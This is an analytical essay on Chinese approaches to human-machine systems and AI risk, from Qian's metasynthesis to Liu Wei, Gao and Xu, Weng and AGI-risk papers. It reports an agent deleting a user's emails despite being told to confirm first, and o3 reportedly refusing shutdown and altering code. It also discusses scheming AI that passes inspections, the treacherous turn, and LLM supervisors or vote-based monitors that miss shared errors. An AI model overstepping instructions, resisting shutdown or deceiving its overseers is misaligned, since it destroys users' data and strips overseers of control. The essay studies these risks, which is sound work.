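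The team had built software that experts could use together, and Li and Zhu credit the project with considerable technical progress. They report favourable comments from both the demonstration and a briefing to Jiang Zemin, then China's president. It is much less clear whether the economic advice was any good. *META-SYNTHESIS SYSTEM APPROACH TO KNOWLEDGE SCIENCE* presents a test on economic growth as a new paradigm for macroeconomic problems. But Li and Zhu quote Gu and Tang's admission that "satisfying and convincing results have not yet been gained". A demonstration couldn't have shown whether the advice was good. To find out, the team would have had to record its forecasts in advance, over several years, and compare them with those of one good economist and one model running alone.

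### A committee with computers

Cao argues that metasynthesis differs from an ordinary committee because the group sets out to solve a problem, not merely to agree, and uses data, models and simulation throughout. A sceptic might see little difference, since ministries have always gathered experts, shown them figures and asked for a recommendation. The grain case gives Cao's argument some support. Building the first model turned a vague hope about "a modest supplement" into a figure that the poverty specialist could attack, a step that ordinary committees often never reach.

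The reply is weaker on how the process ends. In Cao's last step, modelling stops when the experts agree with the model's performance. A group that shares a mistake can therefore build it into a model, see it confirmed in the simulation and stop, and this would count as a success by the method's own standard. Gu and colleagues evidently saw the gap, because they wrote that they wished to test the validity of their models with social and computer tests. Such tests could show that the method had failed even when the experts agreed. If its forecasts were no better than those the same experts made without the hall, the expense would be hard to justify.

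Li and Zhu instead question whose views count. They distinguish a lack of information from a conflict of interests, and say that Qian dealt only with the first. Experts in the hall can calculate that the poorest families will be 4% short, but deciding whether other taxpayers should cover the difference involves a conflict of interests, and neither group takes part. Li and Zhu call the process "elite-only" and say it discards whatever isn't turned into a number. They also report that some insiders on the macroeconomic project called the halls "the emperor's new clothes".

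Li and Zhu are not neutral, since they favour two alternatives and Zhu helped develop one of them, but the history supports them. In 1979 Li Yaozi, a Chinese-born colleague in America, wrote to Qian that systems engineers should also study human relations and motives, and Qian put the suggestion aside. Gu Jifa, who also worked on the macroeconomic project, later took it up with Zhu in a method called *wuli–shili–renli* (roughly, the nature of things, the organisation of work and human relations). Xu Guozhi, Qian's companion on the voyage home, supported the change. In the second alternative, experimental policy research, the interest groups argue and bargain with each other, each helped by its own team of experts. People within the tradition thus answered the complaint by changing Qian's original method, which has no step for people who understand the facts equally well but want different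 things.

Miao has a different objection, which Wang and colleagues report: researchers have concentrated on applications and have yet to build the theory. *understanding meta synthesis approach* (2009), a sympathetic account, concedes that foreign researchers paid little attention at first, but says this changed after 2000.

### People lead, machines assist

Qian, Yu and Dai gave people the decisions at critical points and left the laborious work to machines. Cao's formula for the same rule is "human-machine-cooperated, but human-centered", with people in control of the problem-solving. (Cao is not entirely strict about it, and elsewhere in the same paper allows automated systems to play the major role in some problems.)

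In 1990 the rule hardly needed defending, because computers couldn't read a report or recognise that a model had left out hoarding. Sun explains the human role in the same way, saying that no mathematical tool could handle every feature of such a system, so people had to connect judgement with calculation. On this reading, the rule gives people and machines the tasks each does better, and it loses its justification wherever the machine becomes the better judge.

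Requiring humans to lead can make the final answers less accurate. Suppose experts answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a machine answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26% of the questions, and the machine will be right in about 69% of those cases. If the experts always keep their own answers, 80% of the final answers will be correct, the same as without the machine. If they always defer to the machine, the figure rises to 90%, but they lead in name only. They could beat both figures by overruling the machine only when they have relevant knowledge it lacks, but the rule includes no method for recognising those cases.

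Metasynthesis makes the problem worse because the experts also judge the models. Their review can catch a bad model, but if a model produces a surprising result that is true, they may send the model back for revision until it gives the answer they expected.

Another defence of human leadership is that people should decide what a society aims for, and answer for the result, even if machines are better forecasters. This defence requires an account of whose aims count, which Li and Zhu find missing in Qian's work.

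### Language models in the hall

In the June 2026 preprint, Sun tries to rebuild metasynthesis around large language models, in a design called EmSys. Human experts set the goals and limits and suggest a first hypothesis, and AI agents turn this into a model. A large population of language-model agents, each with its own role, then acts out the situation in a simulated world. A supervising program looks for the causes of what happened and steps in if the agents break the limits. If the result misses the goals, the process starts again from the model.

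In the grain case, thousands of simulated families would hear the rumour and decide for themselves whether to hoard. This is attractive because older simulations contained only the behaviour that programmers had thought of and written into them.

Sun acknowledges that this changes the 1990 rule that people lead and machines assist. People now set the goals and act as final arbiters, while language models do most of the thinking in between. The supervisor may be a group of human experts or another set of language models. If it is a set of language models, it may well miss the same errors as the agents it checks, and the human arbiters would see only what it passes on.

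The mathematics in the paper doesn't yet make up for the lack of experiments, and some of it looks wrong. Sun states that when experts, data and models are independent sources, their synthesis can hold no more information than the source with the least. But a synthesis that only listed the contents of all three would hold the sum of their information.

Sun reports no empirical test of EmSys, a proof of concept that still needs a complete implementation and large-scale trials. Sun also warns that two runs with the same settings may produce different results. This is a particular danger because the method stops when the experts are satisfied, so they could keep running it until they liked the answer. Testing EmSys on past events would also be difficult. A language model asked in 2026 to predict how SARS affected China's growth has probably been trained on accounts of what happened, so a fair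 trial would have to use future events.

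## From cockpits to AI: human-machine-environment intelligence

In Sun's design, people make the final decisions even though language models do most of the reasoning. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory for human-computer interaction and cognitive engineering at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, defends this arrangement on the grounds that machines can calculate but have no values. Liu is also the clearest personal link between the 1981 discipline and Chinese writing on AI risk.

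### A doctorate from Beihang

Liu earned a doctorate in man-machine-environment system engineering at Beihang University, according to the biography in *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence* (Liu, 2023). A Beihang degree alone is weak evidence of Long's influence. The biography at the end of Liu's *On Some Important Issues about Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is stronger evidence, because it lists the discipline as a research interest and includes a book by Liu on computer simulation in it. For someone who never worked at Long's institute, Liu passes the test of people about as well as possible.

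The citations show a weaker link to Qian and Long. The 2023 book quotes Qian on the human body as an open and complex giant system. It also says Qian thought nobody had found general methods for such systems, which is odd because Qian had proposed metasynthesis as one. Liu traces the field's origins to Cambridge University, where British researchers built an experimental cockpit in 1940 to study pilots' mistakes. Liu's own visit to Cambridge ended in October 2013, and Liu became uneasy about machine learning after returning. A later essay, Liu (2026), *Thoughts on intelligence*, has eleven references, including six to Liu's own work and none to Qian or Long.

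Liu's essays use the discipline's vocabulary, but not its seven research areas or its weighted sum of safety, efficiency and economy. The 2023 book opens by describing the high American death toll from COVID-19 in 2020 as a large-scale imbalance between people, machines and environment, but Liu doesn't measure any of the three.

### Situation awareness, calculation and scheming

Situation awareness is a pilot's grasp of what is going on. The American engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as perceiving, understanding and predicting. For example, a pilot sees the fuel gauge falling, works out that a tank is leaking and realises that the aircraft won't reach its destination.

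The Chinese term for situation awareness, 态势感知, has four characters. Liu (2025), *人机环境系统融合智能* ("Fused intelligence of the human-machine-environment system"), defines 态 as the state of things at one moment, 势 as their potential to change, 感 as a response to a stimulus and 知 as an understanding of it. Liu then reverses each pair to get a new term, 势态知感. In the 2026 essay, the usual order stands for an accurate picture of the present, which machines build from sensor data, and the reversed order stands for flexible anticipation of the future. Liu has therefore made Endsley's third level, prediction, a separate ability.

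Liu's best-known distinction, between *jisuan* (计算) and *suanji* (算计), comes from a similar reversal. *Jisuan* means calculation. *Suanji*, the same characters reversed, means scheming in everyday Chinese, which includes weighing interests, guessing how others will react and hiding one's aims. Liu also uses the word for intuition, analogy and invention. Newton was calculating when he worked out the orbits of the planets, while his inspiration from the falling apple was *suanji*. Liu calls the two together *jisuanji* (计算计), which sounds almost exactly like the Chinese word for "computer".

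Liu ties calculation to facts and *suanji* to values, since people scheme to get something they want. In the 2023 book's terms, machines deal with "be" and people with "should". For example, a program might estimate that an operation gives a patient a 70% chance of two more years. Liu would leave people to decide whether two years in and out of hospital are worth having, because that is a question of value.

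The division is not strict. The 2026 essay's examples of anticipation include a medical system that predicts the course of an illness and a weather service that uses a climate model, so machines already do part of the work assigned to humans. According to the 2025 book, *suanji* itself can sometimes be a process of calculation.

### Four sources of risk and two hundred emails

Liu set out an account of AI risk in November 2023, when a change of leadership at OpenAI had drawn attention to how companies govern AI. The article, Liu's *Watch out for the risks in the development, safety and governance*, names four sources of harm:

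- people, either bad people who use AI for evil or good people who use it wrongly;
- the machine, through software bugs and hardware failures;
- adverse changes in the environment that send AI out of control;
- combinations of the three.

This resembles the 1981 discipline's division into parts and combinations, but Liu's concept of the environment is broader. It can include the law and the public, because the article's goal is intelligent systems that can cope with natural, social, real and virtual surroundings.

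TMTPost's *Deleting Database and Emails* (2026) reports an accident from early 2026 involving Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. Yue had told OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself), to confirm before acting. It deleted more than 200 important emails without asking, and Yue had to rush back to her computer to stop it. The table tests Liu's four headings by applying them to this case, but the remedies it lists are not Liu's.

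| Source of risk | What it suggests looking at | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Yue trusted a written instruction to restrain the agent | Try the agent on a copy of the mailbox first |
| Machine | The agent acted without confirmation | Block deletion until the owner presses a button |
| Environment | A real mailbox is large, untidy and full of things that matter | Keep deleted mail for 30 days |
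| Combination | The agent worked fast while its owner was away from the computer | Put a stop button on the owner's phone |

The headings are useful here because they draw attention to the permissions, the mailbox and the distance between Yue and the computer. All four remedies would help even if nobody ever found out why the agent ignored its instruction.

But somebody ought to find out, and Liu's scheme is weak on that question. The machine heading covers bugs and hardware failures. An agent that usually obeys an instruction but occasionally drops it may have no bug in the ordinary sense, because its makers trained it on examples instead of writing a rule that a programmer could correct. Calling this a bug anyway would not help an engineer work out where to look. Liu's headings better suit the other accident in TMTPost's report, in which a single extra space wiped out a database. That was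 either a human slip or a machine fault, depending on whether a person or the machine typed the space.

No accident could count as evidence against the scheme, either, because every accident involves people, a machine, its surroundings or some mixture of them. That is acceptable in a checklist, which only has to stop investigators from forgetting something. But a theory of AI risk would have to identify which sources matter most, and Liu doesn't rank them. In the article, Liu proposes shared ethical guidelines, laws and cooperation between disciplines. These proposals are reasonable, but Liu could have reached them without the four headings.

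### Can machines only calculate?

Liu's case for human leadership is scattered over the books and essays. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines only calculate.
2. Calculation deals with facts and cannot produce values.
3. Important decisions depend on values.
4. People have values, so people must lead.

The first step is supported largely by examples from older software. The 2023 book's main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Liu points out that it pursued a fixed goal under fixed rules. In *Understanding Human-Machine Intelligence*, Liu (2022) goes further and claims there is an "uncrossable boundary" between AI, which is logical, and human intelligence, which need not be.

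According to the 2026 essay, calculation follows clear rules, proceeds logically, and produces output that anyone who knows the input and the rules can predict. AI agents fit this description badly. Ma (马), reporting for the Global Times, describes agents as systems that perceive their surroundings, plan, decide and carry out tasks. In February 2026 so many people asked one of them, Qianwen, to order milk tea that its servers crashed at one point. Even for a simple task like ordering tea, the user names only the result and the software works out the steps. Yue's agent was less predictable still. The 2023 book says that intelligence differs from automation because its output is unpredictable and sometimes unexpected, and by that standard the agent was showing intelligence when it deleted the emails.

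Computers only calculate, so a defender of Liu could reply that an agent is still calculating underneath. But this describes how the machine works inside and sets no obvious limit on what it can do. A chess program also only calculates, and it can beat the best human players. The same objection applies to Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who says in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) that large models rely mainly on statistical computation to produce the most probable output and lack genuine perception.

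Liu partly concedes the point. The 2026 essay says in one passage that AI research has neglected *suanji*, or perhaps has been unable to study it. It later says that deep-learning models show *suanji* when they reason flexibly about unfamiliar tasks, much as an expert goes beyond the manual. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the second fits the agents of 2026 better.

Liu relies on the philosopher David Hume, who doubted that we can derive what ought to be from what is. Many philosophers accept this, but it means that people can't derive values from facts alone either. People get their values from feeling, upbringing and culture, and a machine might get a working substitute from its training. The 2023 article accepts that "human-encoded values" can influence what a model produces, and claims only that models cannot proactively express values of their own.

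Liu's definition of "should" weakens the argument further. In the 2023 book, "be" means taking any value of the quantities that describe a thing, and "should" means taking the maximum. If three treatments score 4, 7 and 9 on a scale of benefit, "be" could be any of these scores and "should" is 9. Choosing the scale is hard, because one patient may care most about living longer and another about avoiding pain. But a machine that has the scale can work out what should happen by Liu's definition, since it only has to pick the highest score.

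Machines can also learn something about the scale. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese review from 2025, describes an algorithm by Shi and colleagues that learns a person's moral preferences from feedback in text-based games. The algorithm depends on the simplified world of the games and works poorly when values conflict. It therefore judges values poorly, but it can be improved, and Liu's argument holds only if machines cannot judge values at all.

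Few people would dispute that important decisions depend on values. But the word "lead" covers both choosing the aims and controlling what the machine does to achieve them, and Liu's argument is about the aims. Yue had already chosen an aim and added a sensible rule when the failure occurred. Having values also isn't enough to make someone a good leader, as Liu acknowledges by starting the list of risks with bad people.

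### Human leadership without the premise

If a future system judged what people value as reliably as a thoughtful person does, Liu's argument would give people no reason to stay in charge, though they would have other reasons.

One reason is that people have a right to decide about their own lives. A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is the better judge of the patient's welfare, and the same is true if the surgeon is a machine. This reason is strong when the decision belongs to a particular person, but much weaker for a task such as balancing the load on a power grid, where nearly everyone wants the same result.

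Another reason to keep a human check is caution. A system may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and people who have given up control may be unable to take it back. The check takes time and sometimes reduces accuracy, but these losses are usually smaller than the harm from a failure people can no longer correct. This reason weakens as evidence of the system's reliability builds up.

Caution matters most if machines acquire *suanji* in its everyday sense of scheming. A machine that could hide its intentions might pass every inspection while pursuing other goals. Liu treats AI's lack of *suanji* as a defect that people make up for, but from a safety standpoint it is reassuring. If AI systems turn out to be able to scheme, Liu's argument for human leadership fails, but the case for human control becomes stronger.

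The conclusion therefore still holds, but it requires different measures. Leaving value questions to people is enough if machines can't make value judgments. But if machines may scheme, people also need to inspect them, limit what they can do and be able to stop them, though they don't have to approve every step.

Liu's forecasts are less consistent with human leadership than his argument is. The 2022 article predicts that machines will guide some non-critical matters. The 2025 book divides the development of human-machine intelligence into four stages. In the first, people and machines work separately, connected by simple interfaces. In the last, person and computer would merge completely into a new agent that learns and evolves by itself, leaving no separate person to lead.

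### Partners, but not equals

Other Chinese engineers and psychologists came by different routes to the view that humans should lead. In *人机一体化系统科学与技术* ("The science and technology of human-machine integration"), Chen Ying of Zhejiang University and Lu Yongxiang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (1995) proposed a "humachine system" in which people and machines would perceive, think, decide and work together. Each would do what it does best, and together they would surpass human ability.

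Chen and Lu have a better claim than most to Qian's tradition. They quote his 1991 remark that research should aim at intelligent systems that combine people and machines and must not leave people out, and they cite Dai Ruwei, Qian's co-author on open complex giant systems. They also borrow Qian's word "metasynthesis", but use it to mean a close blending of human and machine parts. They cite American work too, including a prediction by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum that people and computers would become something like colleagues.

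Chen and Lu put people at the centre and also call people and machines equal partners, without explaining how both can be true. They describe the person as the most uncertain part of the system and, because people are prone to error, in one respect the weakest. They therefore call for "super-robustness", meaning that the whole system should keep working when the person doesn't perform as expected. An engineer who followed this principle would sometimes have to let the machine overrule the person.

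The computer scientist Zheng Nanning is the main Chinese figure behind a third programme, hybrid-augmented intelligence. Xu, Gao and Ge (2024), in *New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science*, cite Zheng's group for the view that machines cannot imitate higher human thinking and that developing machine intelligence in isolation leads to a bottleneck. Like Liu's argument, this one is based on the limits of machines, but it concerns performance and doesn't need a theory of values.

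In *Human-AI interaction* (2021), Xu, Ge and Gao describe two versions of the programme. In the first, a person remains part of the system and corrects it when its confidence in an answer is low. In the second, engineers build a model of human thinking into the machine. Xu and colleagues object that the second isn't a true hybrid, because it doesn't guarantee that a person has the final say.

The first version also has a weakness, because the machine's own confidence determines when the person steps in. Suppose a system reads 1,000 X-rays and makes 20 mistakes, 12 of them among the 100 images it marks as doubtful. A doctor who checks only those 100 can correct at most 12 mistakes. The other 8 go through because the system didn't mark those images as doubtful. Yue's agent may have failed in the same way, since it never asked.

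### Cognitive engineering under a Chinese name

Xu Wei and Gao Zaifeng, psychologists at Zhejiang University, have developed the most detailed of these programmes, human-centred AI. It seems at first to belong to the tradition. Xu and colleagues say that their field studies human-AI interaction from the perspective of the human-machine-environment system, and Gao and colleagues call human-centred AI a systems engineering approach.

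Xu and Ge's *Engineering psychology in the era of artificial intelligence* (2020) cites 95 works, none of them by Qian or Long, although one comes from a Chinese journal of space medicine. The list includes Endsley on situation awareness, Lisanne Bainbridge on the ironies of automation, and Erik Hollnagel and David Woods on joint cognitive systems. These are standard works of cognitive engineering, the mainly Western study of how people think and make mistakes when they work with complex machines. Xu took part in that research and also moved from cockpits to AI, but through Boeing. The references include a 1999 Boeing document on automation, with Xu among its authors, and a 2003 study of how pilots monitor automated flight decks.

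The central idea, the joint cognitive system, comes from Hollnagel and Woods. The engineer studies a person and a tool together as one thinking system and asks how well it performs. The idea had reached China by 1993, when a Chinese article that Chen and Lu cite discussed designing decision aids as joint cognitive systems. Gao and colleagues treat the AI system as a teammate that shares situation awareness, trust and control with the person. They call the two equal in cognitive standing but give the person the final decision. Chen and Lu's paper combines the same two ideas but doesn't say whose judgment prevails when the person and the AI disagree.

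They also extend the system well beyond the workplace. Their framework has four levels: the individual, the organisation, the wider network of organisations and systems, and society. The individual level concerns a person's control over the AI system, and the societal level concerns culture, policy and ethics. This fills the gap in the 1981 discipline's idea of environment, largely by using sociotechnical systems theory, which began with a British study of coal mining in 1951.

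Gao and colleagues want people in control because machines can do too much, whereas Liu's reason is that machines can do too little. They cite a report that in May 2025 OpenAI's model o3 refused an instruction to shut down and altered system code, and they conclude that AI is no longer a mere tool once an algorithm disobeys to preserve itself. Their source is an article on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, and self-preservation is only one interpretation, since a model might also block a shutdown because its training rewarded finishing the task. Their argument will last longer than Liu's, because each advance in AI strengthens their premise and weakens Liu's.

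### Authority and trust when lives are at stake

Both arguments leave open who should have control at a given moment. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* bases the answer on uncertainty. It says people should lead when a task is open-ended and hard to predict, machines should lead when it is routine, and the two should share decisions when their strengths complement each other. The review also says these systems cannot operate independently in safety-critical work, because trust between people and machines is imperfect and ethical constraints apply.

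This is sensible but hard to apply. A car on a clear motorway has a routine task until it runs into fog, and somebody or something has to notice the change. The review is also inconsistent about driverless cars. It lists them among systems in which people are bystanders who cannot intervene, although driving is safety-critical. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a person should have the final say over every self-driving car, remotely if necessary. They criticise the American engineering standard for allowing the most automated cars to run without human monitoring.

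(The review also cites both Liu and a speech by Qian on the 1981 discipline. The speech appears among early landmarks such as J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 article on man-computer symbiosis, so it probably serves as a piece of history. All eight military systems in the review's table come from American or British developers.)

A driver who trusts a partly automated car too little keeps interfering, and one who trusts it too much stops watching. Xu and colleagues report that excessive trust and inattention contributed to several fatal crashes of such cars, as they had to earlier accidents with automated systems. They favour matching drivers' trust to what the system can do. Gao's group tested this with a display that showed drivers what the car perceived, how it understood the scene and what it predicted. Drivers who understood the car better adjusted their trust more readily as conditions changed.

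Gao and colleagues also want AI systems to estimate how far to rely on people. A system could do this by monitoring a person's condition, behaviour and performance. This would be useful with a drowsy driver, since tired drivers more often fail to take back control when a car hands it over, according to the 2025 review. But if the system has good evidence that a driver is unfit to take over, the car must either limit the driver's authority or hand over control anyway.

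Gao and colleagues have also studied airliners with one pilot instead of two, where the problem is more acute. They propose that the cockpit system stay predictable, a ground station share information and responsibility, and the pilot keep final control. If the pilot collapses, final control has to pass to the ground or to the machine, and the designers must decide which before the flight.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know the best way to transfer control between people and AI systems. They also lack long-term data on whether people who work with such systems lose their skills. Skill loss would matter for every version of human leadership, because a pilot who rarely flies by hand may still have the authority to take over but no longer be able to do it safely.

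## Where Chinese academic writing places the source of AI risk

Liu Wei's list of risks gives equal weight to people, the machine and the environment. Most other Chinese academics who write about AI risk emphasize one source of it. Safety engineers tend to focus on the whole system around an AI, computer scientists on the AI itself, and philosophers on how people and AI affect each other.

### The inspector's checklist

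Safety inspectors in Chinese factories and mines look for hazards under four headings: people, machines, environment and management (人机环管). If a conveyor belt injures a miner, the inspector asks whether the miner was exhausted, whether the belt had a guard, whether the tunnel was too dark, and whether a manager had ordered a double shift. The first three headings match the 1981 discipline, and the fourth is the one Chen Weijiong added for safety at sea.

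Adding management to the checklist is useful for AI. In the case of Summer Yue's deleted emails, Liu Wei's headings cover the user, the agent and the mailbox. An inspector whose list included management would also ask who decided to release an agent that could delete mail without a confirmation button, and whether anyone reviewed that decision. But the checklist is weak evidence of influence from Qian or Long, because American aviation instructors taught a very similar one (man, machine, medium, management) before 1981.

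Wang Yanyu, who works at an institute for the history of science, reviews Chinese attempts to classify the risks of AI in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk", 2020). One author traces the risks to technology, application and management. Another lists six kinds, including misuse, mistakes by managers and technology out of control. Wang complains that most Chinese scholars discuss only data, algorithms and information security, and confuse risk with ethics. He identifies three causes of risk himself: the autonomy of AI, its technical defects and outside social factors such as misuse.

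Wang Yanyu classifies the March 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX as a case of AI out of control. The plane crashed after its automatic trim system misread sensor data and overrode the pilots. The label is odd, because the trim system followed a fixed rule and learned nothing. The label also overlooks failures of design and management. The system relied on a single sensor at a time, Boeing had originally left it out of the pilots' manual, and the American regulator had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing.

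In *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), who work at a school of safety engineering in Changsha, divide AI safety into three levels. The lowest is the AI system's own faults, from unreliable chips to polluted training data. The next is the use of AI to make other things safer, such as cameras that spot workers without helmets. The highest is the new problems that AI brings to society, such as fraud and faked recordings. Wu, Wang and Shi want universities to set up a discipline for each level.

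In a self-driving car, specialists in the first discipline would protect the AI from attacks that deceive its sensors. Specialists in the second would match the AI to the vehicle and maintain it, and those in the third would write safety standards and insurance terms. Wu and colleagues also say that a car can fail without a broken part, and that failures in automated driving often happen because people and machines understand a situation differently, because trust doesn't match ability, or because nobody knows who is responsible.

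They say much less about an AI system that works as built but pursues the wrong goal. They do cite an early paper on controlling superintelligent systems, by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, but list it with helmet cameras among applications of AI to workplace safety. They seem to have mistaken a warning about AI for a contribution to industrial safety.

### An AI Chernobyl

Weng (2025), in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, asks how to prevent an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, argues that ordinary risk control covers only how a danger develops and what harm it does. He adds a first stage, covering who or what causes the danger, and a last stage, covering how the harm affects later generations.

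Weng attributes all AI risk, sudden or slow, to the technical character of AI systems. People and AI systems can't follow each other's reasoning, and AI decisions can be impossible to reverse. A driverless car may recognise a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, so a sensor error becomes a physical movement before anyone can step in.

His remedies, however, are mostly outside the AI. Critical systems would have a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like a circuit breaker. A city that runs on AI would keep a simple offline program to maintain water and power. Owners of robots would pay a deposit in proportion to the worst damage the robots could do, and developers would be responsible for life. (Weng even suggests keeping a group of people away from AI altogether, so that it could never learn how they think. The idea comes from the novel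 *The Three-Body Problem*.)

Locating the source of risk in the AI system is consistent with building the defences around it. Chemical engineers know that chlorine is the dangerous part of a chlorine plant, but they spend most of their effort on tanks, valves and procedures.

Weng uses the name Chernobyl only to convey the size of the disaster, but the accident would also have supported a broader view of causes, because people, machine and management all contributed to it. In 1986 the operators ran a delayed safety test at very low power, with protective systems switched off, on a reactor whose design made it unstable in those conditions. Their instructions had not properly warned them.

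Weng wants planners to treat the worst case as certain, however improbable it is. This sets the minimum standard that the 1981 discipline's weighted sum lacks, but planners who treat every catastrophe as certain can't decide which to spend more on. Weng also weakens the standard by letting the safety threshold change with conditions, to balance safety against efficiency. He compensates users who lose out when the safety level drops, which is reasonable for a late parcel but not for a disaster like Chernobyl.

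Weng's most practical proposal is for developers to supply at least three backups for the same risk, each using a very different technology, since three copies of one backup would share its faults.

### Three components and a vote

Wu Jiangxing, a communications engineer and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has built a large computer security programme on the same principle, which he calls endogenous safety (内生安全, *neisheng anquan*). He assumes that every complex system contains flaws, and perhaps hidden back doors, that nobody will find in time, so he tries to design systems in which an undiscovered flaw does little harm.

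Wu Jiangxing's design sends each input to several components that do the same job but are built differently. An arbiter compares their outputs and accepts the majority answer. The system replaces any component whose output keeps differing from the majority, and it changes the mix of components from time to time so that an attacker can't study a fixed target. Wu first applied the design to network equipment and later extended it to AI, where the components could be differently trained models.

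Suppose there are three components, each of which fails 10% of the time, and their failures are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of them fail:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

The vote has cut the failure rate by almost three quarters. Now suppose that all three also share a flaw that strikes 5% of the time and makes them fail together. The majority then fails in that 5% of cases and in 2.8% of the rest:

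0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7%

About two thirds of the remaining failures come from the shared flaw. Adding more components with the same flaw would never bring the failure rate below 5%.

The calculation assumes that every failure produces the same wrong answer, which slightly understates how well Wu Jiangxing's approach works. If a component can fail in thousands of ways, two failed components will rarely give the same wrong answer, so the arbiter will at least detect that something is wrong. This helps most against accidents and attacks on one design.

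AI models are a harder case because they have so much in common. Three chatbots from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text and been trained in similar ways to please the people who rate them. If all three have learned to give a flattering answer instead of a true one, the vote will confirm the flattering answer, because the arbiter can detect an error only when the models disagree.

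The design comes directly from reliability engineering. Aircraft makers have long used flight computers with different processors or software, so that one fault doesn't disable them all. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, and lectured on it in 1952 at the California Institute of Technology, where Qian was then working. The last chapter of Qian's *Engineering Cybernetics* follows von Neumann's treatment of the subject. An engineer could have met the idea in Qian's book, but also in any course on aircraft electronics, so the method isn't distinctive and the design doesn't pass the test of methods.

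### Computer scientists and the motives of machines

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single system that can handle all kinds of intelligent task. Its seven authors include Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The paper appeared in an engineering journal, with funding from a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. A paper with that background would be a natural place to find systems engineering in Qian's style.

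They start from the machine instead. The dangers they name are models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness beyond human control. They then assess the risk of AGI in three respects:

- **Capability.** They borrow Hans Moravec's picture of human skills as a landscape that a rising sea of computer ability slowly floods. The critical point comes when AI can design AI.
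- **Motivation.** A system that surpasses people in everything may stop obeying them. They call this the "treacherous turn".
- **Behaviour.** People are in the position of an employer who can't fully monitor an employee. An AGI could adapt its strategy to the situation, so good behaviour in early tests says little about how it will behave later.

The treacherous turn and the four ways they discuss of giving an AI safe motives come from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI's makers could write its rules or goals directly, limit its ambitions, start from a system with acceptable motives and make it more intelligent, or specify a procedure by which it works out the right norms for itself. They also use an example familiar from English-language writing, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile might do it by stimulating their facial muscles.

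Liu and colleagues also give an example of immature design, a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for the hardware to store. This was evidently the first Ariane 5, which flew in 1996 with guidance software from the earlier Ariane 4. The software had worked well on the Ariane 4 but failed on the Ariane 5 because the new rocket flew a faster path. A systems engineer would add that the software did what its designers intended, but was used in a rocket it wasn't designed for.

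Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a commentary on three leading researchers, matches the paper's sources of danger with an earlier Western list of assurance, robustness and specification. It also rightly criticises the paper as confused. Liu and colleagues hope in one passage to develop human-like consciousness, but in another treat consciousness as what makes AGI dangerous. They call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AI human values, then say in the next paragraph that imitating how those values evolved would be extremely difficult.

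Wang Yanyu is concerned about AI systems that can change their goals or form new ones and then act on them, which they could do without being conscious. He describes seven routes to such systems, including AI systems that learn from one another and programs that improve their own code. He is less concerned about a machine becoming conscious and deciding to control humanity, which he regards as a topic for philosophers.

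Huang has returned to the subject often since 2021. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 he preferred faster work on defences, arguing that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt the spear. Logogram finds that the academy he chairs has not been a major producer of safety research.

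Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, also places the danger in the machine, but in its weaknesses more than its strengths. He argues that systems trained on data lack robustness and that people can neither explain nor fully control them. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control of very simple ones. He doesn't think better engineering can remove the danger completely, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

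### When people adjust to the machine

In 2025 Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his colleagues proposed "super co-alignment", in which people and AI systems would both revise their values as they learned to live together. People would oversee AI from outside and keep the final decision, and AI systems would develop enough self-awareness and empathy to work out what people want.

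This is attractive because human values change, and an AI system with the values of 1950 would be a poor adviser today. But if people's values may move towards the AI's, someone has to tell whether people have learned something or the system has manipulated them, and the two can feel the same to the people involved.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, fear that people have begun to adapt their values to AI, which they call "reverse value alignment". They describe three stages. In the first, an AI system appears to share human values because nobody can see inside it, and companies sell it as ethically sound. In the second, people come to rely on it, phrase their thoughts to suit it and leave more of their judgements to it. In the third, which they call reverse colonisation, people value whatever AI can calculate and neglect the rest. Sun and Wang compare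 this with the philosopher Hegel's account of a master who comes to depend on his servant.

In a hypothetical school that marks essays with AI, the pupils notice that the system gives higher marks to short paragraphs and a balanced conclusion, so they write that way. The teachers see the marks rise and begin to teach that style. After some years everyone at the school believes that this is good writing, though neither the staff nor the company that made the system decided it.

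It is plausible that using AI systems could change people's values in dangerous ways, but there is little evidence that this is happening. Sun and Wang open with a 2025 experiment in which researchers retrained an apparently well-behaved model on a narrow coding task and it began to misbehave in many other ways. The experiment shows how fragile a model's alignment can be, but it isn't evidence that people's values are changing. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's judgements before and after long use of an AI system and compare them with those of people who hadn't used it.

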